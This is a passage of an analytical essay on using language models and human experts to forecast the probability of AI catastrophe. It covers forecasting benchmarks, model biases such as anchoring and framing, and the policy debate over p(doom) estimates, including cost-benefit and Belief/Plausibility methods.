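The models' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is three times that of the LEAP experts, who answered a similar question. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, the models gave 8.5% and the experts 4.2%, and almost all of this difference comes from AI. Subtracting the AI estimates leaves the models at about 2.5% for other causes and the experts at about 2.2%.

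The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two averaged 6%, so each was between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the estimates were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's was far lower. Fable 5.1 gave at least three times the probability that Opus 5 did, although Anthropic made both.

The line-up will change as companies release stronger models, so the median can move without any news about the world. Suppose the middle two forecasts were 5% and 7%. If a new model with a forecast of 8% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to 7.25%. The institute also publishes each model's forecast separately, so readers can check for this.

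AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, including epidemics and cyberattacks. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. This equates a death with $2.2 million of damage, 22 times the rate in the Delphi study of 272 experts.

The models also forecast how capable AI will be in six months, then estimate the risk if progress is faster than they forecast. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. This increase is small compared with the LEAP experts' twelvefold difference between slow and rapid progress, but six months of slightly faster progress is also a much smaller change in assumptions.

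*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought the models had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast would not show that faster progress causes the extra risk. To study how well models predict causes, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

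### Level with superforecasters

The institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, a test it has run since before AIRO. The questions concern events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. "Dataset" questions come from templates filled with data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about one-off events.

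On the scale Harford (2026) describes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, so even the best forecasters are not close to perfect. Someone would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, which is equivalent to a Brier score of 0.311², or 0.097.

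In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The superforecasters were still ahead of it, but if the two were equally accurate, a lead at least that large would occur by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was 14% to 16%, so those systems may well be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

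AIRO does not use these models. According to Harford, language models without special tuning scored just over 61 on the same scale, a little below ordinary people. AIRO's models probably do better, because they can search the web and include some of the newest available. Alexander thinks general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems. But part of AIRO's credibility still comes from the performance of other companies' software.

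### Which objections still stand

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has challenged the comparison twice. Its early 2026 article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, stated that superforecasters still led the overall ranking and were far ahead on market questions. In July they still ranked first overall, but their lead was not statistically significant, and Cassi's system had passed them on market questions. The article also quoted a superforecaster's warning that, with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually beat the benchmark by chance. Chance is a less convincing explanation now that systems from several companies have reached about the same level. In the survey the article discussed, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

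Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published after the July announcement, objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and rarely updating them, while the AI systems answered different questions two years later. The institute adjusts scores for difficulty but accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn of 2026.

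Good Judgment also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten AI systems "by a large margin" in every comparison. That evidence is also out of date. Metaculus scores a team of ten professionals directly against a team of the ten best bots, so the comparison does not rely on old human forecasts. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant, although individual professionals still took the top four places.

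Another of Good Judgment's objections has held up better. ForecastBench shows AI systems the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Following a good market is sensible, but no comparable price exists for AI catastrophe because no market could pay the winners after human extinction.

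### From next month to 2050

People's accuracy on short-run questions has shown almost no relationship with their estimates of long-run risk, so it is little help in deciding whose estimate to believe. There is no evidence yet that language models are different. A system needs only 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main ranking, but nobody will know for decades how well today's models forecast events in 2050.

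ForecastBench is also poorly suited to checking very small probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 0.5% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events. If it is well calibrated, about five will happen, though the count will often be off by two just by chance. If the true probability were half as large, about two or three would happen. Even 1,000 such questions could therefore leave it unclear whether the model's probabilities were twice as high as they should be.

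Language models' greatest strength as forecasters is fast, thorough research, which helps less with AI catastrophe. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdraws that view. He still considers the models' judgement generally worse than people's, but thinks they make up for it by doing in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia to answer a single question. Such research lets a model base a forecast on how often similar things have happened. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so the forecast depends more on what de Neufville considers the models' weaker judgement.

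Alexander reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

### Four models, two companies and one internet

Language models learn from human writing, which includes decades of argument about AI risk and most of the published estimates. AIRO's models can also look those estimates up. Their medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are close to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, as the table shows. This could be a coincidence, but we would also expect it if the models gave a lot of weight to published expert opinion. The institute could investigate by counting how often the models list such estimates among their sources, or by blocking those pages and rerunning the forecasts, though blocking would not remove what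 the models had already learned in training.

Mistakes in published estimates can spread the same way. The institute's launch post says Dario Amodei put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%, but he was answering a looser question and named no period. A model that reads the post may repeat the error as a fact about expert opinion.

Models trained on much the same text are also likely to make the same errors. If the four models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible figure, their average would be only about as informative as that of 1.2 independent forecasters. Running each model a thousand times would not remove these shared errors, because repetition reduces only the random variation in each model's answers.

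After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further on how to respond, including on sensitive subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made all four of AIRO's models, have a commercial interest in what people believe about AI risk. Their training could also push estimates up or down, even unintentionally, and outsiders cannot easily measure the effect.

*OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on a range of scenarios and found that 14 leaned towards optimism and two, both from Anthropic, towards pessimism. Differences between models explained 35% of the variation, while the subject area explained 4%. But a model's general lean is a poor guide to its estimates of AI risk, since an Anthropic model gave AIRO's lowest figure for 2050. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it, so the bias appeared only when models had to work out a probability themselves, as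 they must for AI catastrophe.

### Simulated experts in a risk model

For SaferAI, Murray and colleagues compared estimates from nine cybersecurity specialists with estimates from language models playing the part of experts. Both groups estimated the same factors in the one scenario that the specialists assessed. The models' answers were close to the specialists' for probabilities, such as the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the models often estimated a much smaller effect from AI than the specialists did. The models' estimates of total risk were therefore lower, and the gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable.

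The models' estimates also showed less uncertainty than the specialists', especially about the most capable AI. A cautious reader would want more uncertainty there, because the most capable AI is the least like anything on record. Simulated experts may share too many assumptions to reproduce the disagreement in a real panel.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and with only nine specialists, one unusual answer could have widened the gap. If the specialists were right, SaferAI's other eight scenarios may understate how much AI helps criminals. Models gave lower estimates than people for cybercrime but higher ones for AI catastrophe in a different project, so no simple correction would turn a model's answer into a human expert's.

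### Anchors and wording

Numbers in a prompt can influence a model's answer, much as the wheel of fortune influenced Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found mostly positive effects of this kind, called anchoring, in six open-source models, though their strength varied widely. Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies in which anchoring was weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In a third study it cites, anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when researchers told them to ignore the number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models with low confidence in their answers remain susceptible even when those answers are accurate, which is relevant here because low confidence would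 be appropriate on a question like AI catastrophe.

A language model may be right to move its forecast towards a number it has seen if the number comes from a knowledgeable source, but it should ignore one from a random generator. When a model adjusts its forecast after reading expert estimates, its answer is partly a summary of those estimates, so anyone who treats it as independent support for the experts' view is counting the same evidence twice.

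Wording also affects models' answers. *FramingQA* (2026) kept the facts fixed and changed whether the question named the right answer or a wrong one. For example, one version might ask whether a contract expires in May, and another whether it expires in June. Models gave inconsistent answers to questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics, even though the correct answers were in the text. A model answering a question about 2050 has no such text to check its answer against.

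These effects are much easier to measure in models than in people. A person who sees several versions of a question may adjust their answers to match, but a researcher can give each version to a fresh copy of the same model, none of which has seen the other versions. The institute could use this method to test whether AIRO's 6% estimate changes when the question mentions loss of control, asks for odds instead of a percentage, or comes with a list of unlikely events, as in the institute's experiment with the public.

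## The dispute over using such probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and that a forecaster's hunch is not good enough. They have in mind restrictions such as limits on releasing open AI models, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them. They don't object to using such forecasts in research or to guide companies, and they largely accept that a one-off event can have a probability.

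### Three ways to support a number

Forecasters can estimate probabilities from past cases, but they have no agreed set of cases for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, don't show how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. They concede that other forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Car insurers, for example, have to choose which drivers' records to use, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on that choice.

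A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, even though that has no precedent. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to large asteroids. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of AI have no comparable theory. Some have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs as much as a brain, but they can't use that estimate to work out whether people would keep control.

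The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the middle half of superforecasters put it between roughly zero and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

### Can a track record help?

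People trust some forecasters because of their track record, without hearing their reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show who is good at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On an event with a true probability p below 1%, G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − p)², which averages about 0.00003. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so F's average lead over all events is about 0.0000003. Luck moves the score on a single event by about a million times that lead. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

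That figure assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, as people do in a tournament, their scores differ only on the rare events, and most of the luck cancels out. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%. Both numbers are far larger than the 59 questions in the 2022 tournament, but Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they call such overestimates "simply empirically undetectable".

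Their other objection, that forecasting skill may not carry over to AI, is harder to answer. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because predicting elections is so unlike predicting aliens. A forecaster could likewise pass a test of 800 forecasts about rare shipwrecks and epidemics and still be wrong about AI. Scored forecasts so far give no reason to assume that the skill carries over.

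### Unearned authority and inflated estimates

Most probabilities people meet in daily life come from data, so a percentage sounds better founded than a word like "unlikely". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that journalists hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science and take it for an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, adds that such a number has no support beyond the speaker's reputation, and that the average of many baseless numbers is also baseless.

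People who hear these estimates also disagree about what counts as high. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts express vague fears as precise figures, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. Worried people are more likely to join the field, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, which some forecasting sites use, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something with a one-in-a-million chance loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor say this gives an unsure forecaster a reason to report the high end of their range.

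More exactly, the forecaster should report the average, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% does best by reporting 0.505%. This is about five times the geometric mean of 0.1%, so it may look inflated. But a government weighing costs against benefits needs the average, so here the scoring rule produces the right number for policy.

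Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They say the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it can't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The forecaster Molly Hickman, who then worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone who takes a position on AI policy has some model of the risk, and that leaving out the number only hides that model. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, for example, Hickman asks by how much. They also remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic,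 which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%. Aryeh Englander argued in a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published their essay, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a good policy should hold up whether the risk is high or negligible.

Another reply is that rough numbers are clearer than words. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander imagines an expert reporting that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 25% chance, and a space agency might plan very differently for each. Alexander accepts that people should hold their estimates for AI more loosely than those for Mars, but thinks a number is still the best way to state a loosely held view.

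Inconsistencies are also easier to find in numbers than in phrases such as "extremely unlikely", as one of Hickman's own examples shows. The sceptic in the example puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but also gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, after which they would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. Those last two figures alone imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

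Hickman's third argument is that governments already rely on judgement where there are few precedents. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet officials must still consider whether an action would make another use more likely. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, published commentary ranged from calling it a "distinct possibility" to flatly denying it would happen. Metaculus users put the probability at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. The example is good support for forecasting wars but weaker support for forecasting AI extinction, because the Ukraine question resolved within three months and forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border.

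Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can have a probability for a unique event, but deny that a government can use that probability to justify coercion. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses this argument when it accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

### When 1% and 20% lead to the same decision

Some decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would kill 800 million people and that a government values each life at $1 million, so the loss is $800 trillion. A safeguard costs $10 billion and would prevent one in ten such catastrophes. If p is the probability of a catastrophe without it, the expected benefit is

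p × 0.1 × $800 trillion

At a probability of 0.1%, the expected benefit is $80 billion, eight times the cost. At 0.001%, it is $0.8 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs. The benefit equals the cost at 0.0125%. The table adds two measures that cost more and would also reduce the risk by a tenth.

| Measure | Cost | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.001%? | At 0.1%? | At 1%? | At 20%? |
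|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $10 billion | 0.0125% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long pause | $5 trillion | 6.25% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Wide ban | $20 trillion | 25% | No | No | No | No |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree to buy the safeguard and reject the ban. Their disagreement matters only for the pause, because its break-even point lies between their estimates. The tournament's median superforecaster (2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100) and median AI expert (12%) would also disagree only about the pause. If the catastrophe killed everyone instead of a tenth of humanity, every break-even point would fall by a factor of ten, and the pause would be worthwhile even at 1%.

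The example also shows what critics mean by an implicit probability. A government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.0125%, unless it values a life at less than $1 million or doubts that the safeguard works. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about Pascal's wager applies to calculations that treat extinction as infinitely bad, so that any probability above zero justifies any cost. When the loss is finite, as in this example, a small probability can still justify rejecting the safeguard.

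The effect of a measure matters as much as the level of risk. If the safeguard would prevent only one catastrophe in a thousand, its break-even point rises to 1.25%, and people who put the risk at 1% and 20% would no longer agree on whether to adopt it. If a measure would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would, a higher p(doom) strengthens the case against it.

A single p(doom) figure doesn't show how much the risk depends on what people do. Malcolm Sharpe, a commenter at AI Snake Oil, gives the example of an asteroid that we would certainly deflect. Its chance of killing us is close to zero only because we would act, so the low figure is no reason to cancel the deflection. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, objects to p(doom) partly for the same reason. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he asks for estimates that depend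 on what people do, and suggests that people instead name the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction.

Even an argument based only on how much an action would reduce the risk can depend on how high the risk is. The mathematician Timothy Gowers doesn't know how worried to be, but agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives on average. This works if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, but then the risk must be at least that high to begin with. If it means a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure is about 800,000 lives.

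### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

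Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of rolling a star is 4/6. If you guess that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it closes once you have seen every side.

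For AI, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. Lohn's method converts this into a probability of C / (C + N). An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance has a p(doom) of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. But the Plausibility of catastrophe, which is C plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. A policymaker might respond to the first expert's estimate with precautions and to the second's with research.

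Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project could in theory have had the same Belief in catastrophe (0.05%), even though their median estimates differed by a factor of about 250. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this was the case, given the arguments each side made, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

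The brief then combines the estimates of two hypothetical experts, who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. The result depends on how the remaining 85% and 80% are interpreted and on the rule used to combine the estimates.

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
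| All evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| All evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| All evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| All evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules both multiply the experts' figures, which treats each expert as having separate evidence. Dempster's rule discards contradictions and scales up whatever the experts agree on, which can go badly wrong. Suppose one witness is 99% sure that Mustard committed a murder and gives 1% to Green, while another is 99% sure that it was Plum and also gives 1% to Green. Dempster's rule then assigns Green a 100% probability of guilt. Yager's rule avoids this by counting contradictions as ignorance, but it can leave a range of probabilities too wide to guide a decision. Logarithmic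 pooling finds a compromise between the experts' figures, which suits experts who have read the same evidence. When independent experts agree, however, it doesn't add the extra confidence their agreement should provide.

The 4.2% figure also depends on an unstated starting point. The method treats 50% as neutral, so it counts the two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% as evidence against catastrophe and combines them into a figure lower than either. If the starting point were 5%, both estimates would count as evidence for catastrophe, and the same calculation would give 46%.

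Belief and Plausibility do not provide a single number for a cost-benefit calculation. They are also judgements, and Lohn accepts that people have had less practice giving them than giving probabilities. A high Plausibility may alarm policymakers for poor reasons, because any outcome that nobody has evidence against is 100% plausible. The two extra questions are still worth asking, because they take little time and would show whether a 10% estimate is based on evidence or on a lack of it.

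### Choosing with a range

The brief doesn't explain how to choose a policy once the uncertainty has been stated. One option is to use an interval, such as 1% to 20%, and adopt any measure that is worthwhile at both ends. This rule supports the safeguard and rules out the ban, but leaves the pause undecided. Two other rules do decide it. One is to pick the option with the better worst case. The other is to compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been.

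| Expected loss, including the cost of pausing | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $8 trillion | $160 trillion |
| Pause | $12.2 trillion | $149 trillion |
| Regret from not pausing | None | $11 trillion |
| Regret from pausing | $4.2 trillion | None |

Both rules favour the pause. Its worst case is $149 trillion instead of $160 trillion, and its largest regret is $4.2 trillion instead of $11 trillion.

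Both rules still depend on a choice of probability. In this example, the worst-case rule gives the same answer as assuming 20%, so whoever supplies the highest estimate decides the policy. The regret rule gives the same answer as assuming the middle of the range, 10.5%, which is above the pause's break-even point of 6.25%. If the top of the range fell from 20% to 10%, the middle would be 5.5% and the regret rule would count against the pause. A government using either rule therefore has to justify the ends of its range, and experts' estimates of those are no better founded than their p(doom).

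### What to prepare for

An accurate probability might still be of little use. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may have been right, but the company hadn't considered that the demand might be for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, of two people with a p(doom) of 10%, one may have in mind an engineered virus and the other an AI takeover, which call for different defences. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures is a good way to start a conversation about regulation.

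Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, prefers to divide risk into the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. This approach still includes a probability, but a government can also work to reduce vulnerability, for instance by protecting hospitals' computers. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* supports keeping estimates that researchers can check, such as how often current safety methods fail, but objects to combining them into one figure for extinction.

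Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved in this direction. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives little weight to probability forecasts and recommends building resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. When the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action, they answered him in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want stronger justification when a measure restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens those who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather fund better defences in schools, hospitals and power grids, and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which help whether or not AI is behind an attack.

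Like the cheap safeguard in the decision example, such measures can draw support from people with very different estimates. The 2026 essay also argues that keeping powerful models out of circulation would gain at most a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. This is a stronger argument against restrictions than the unreliability of p(doom), because it concerns how much restrictions would achieve, which evidence can test. But the essay deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI could accept all of it and still think that a few months, or a longer pause agreed between countries, would be worthwhile.
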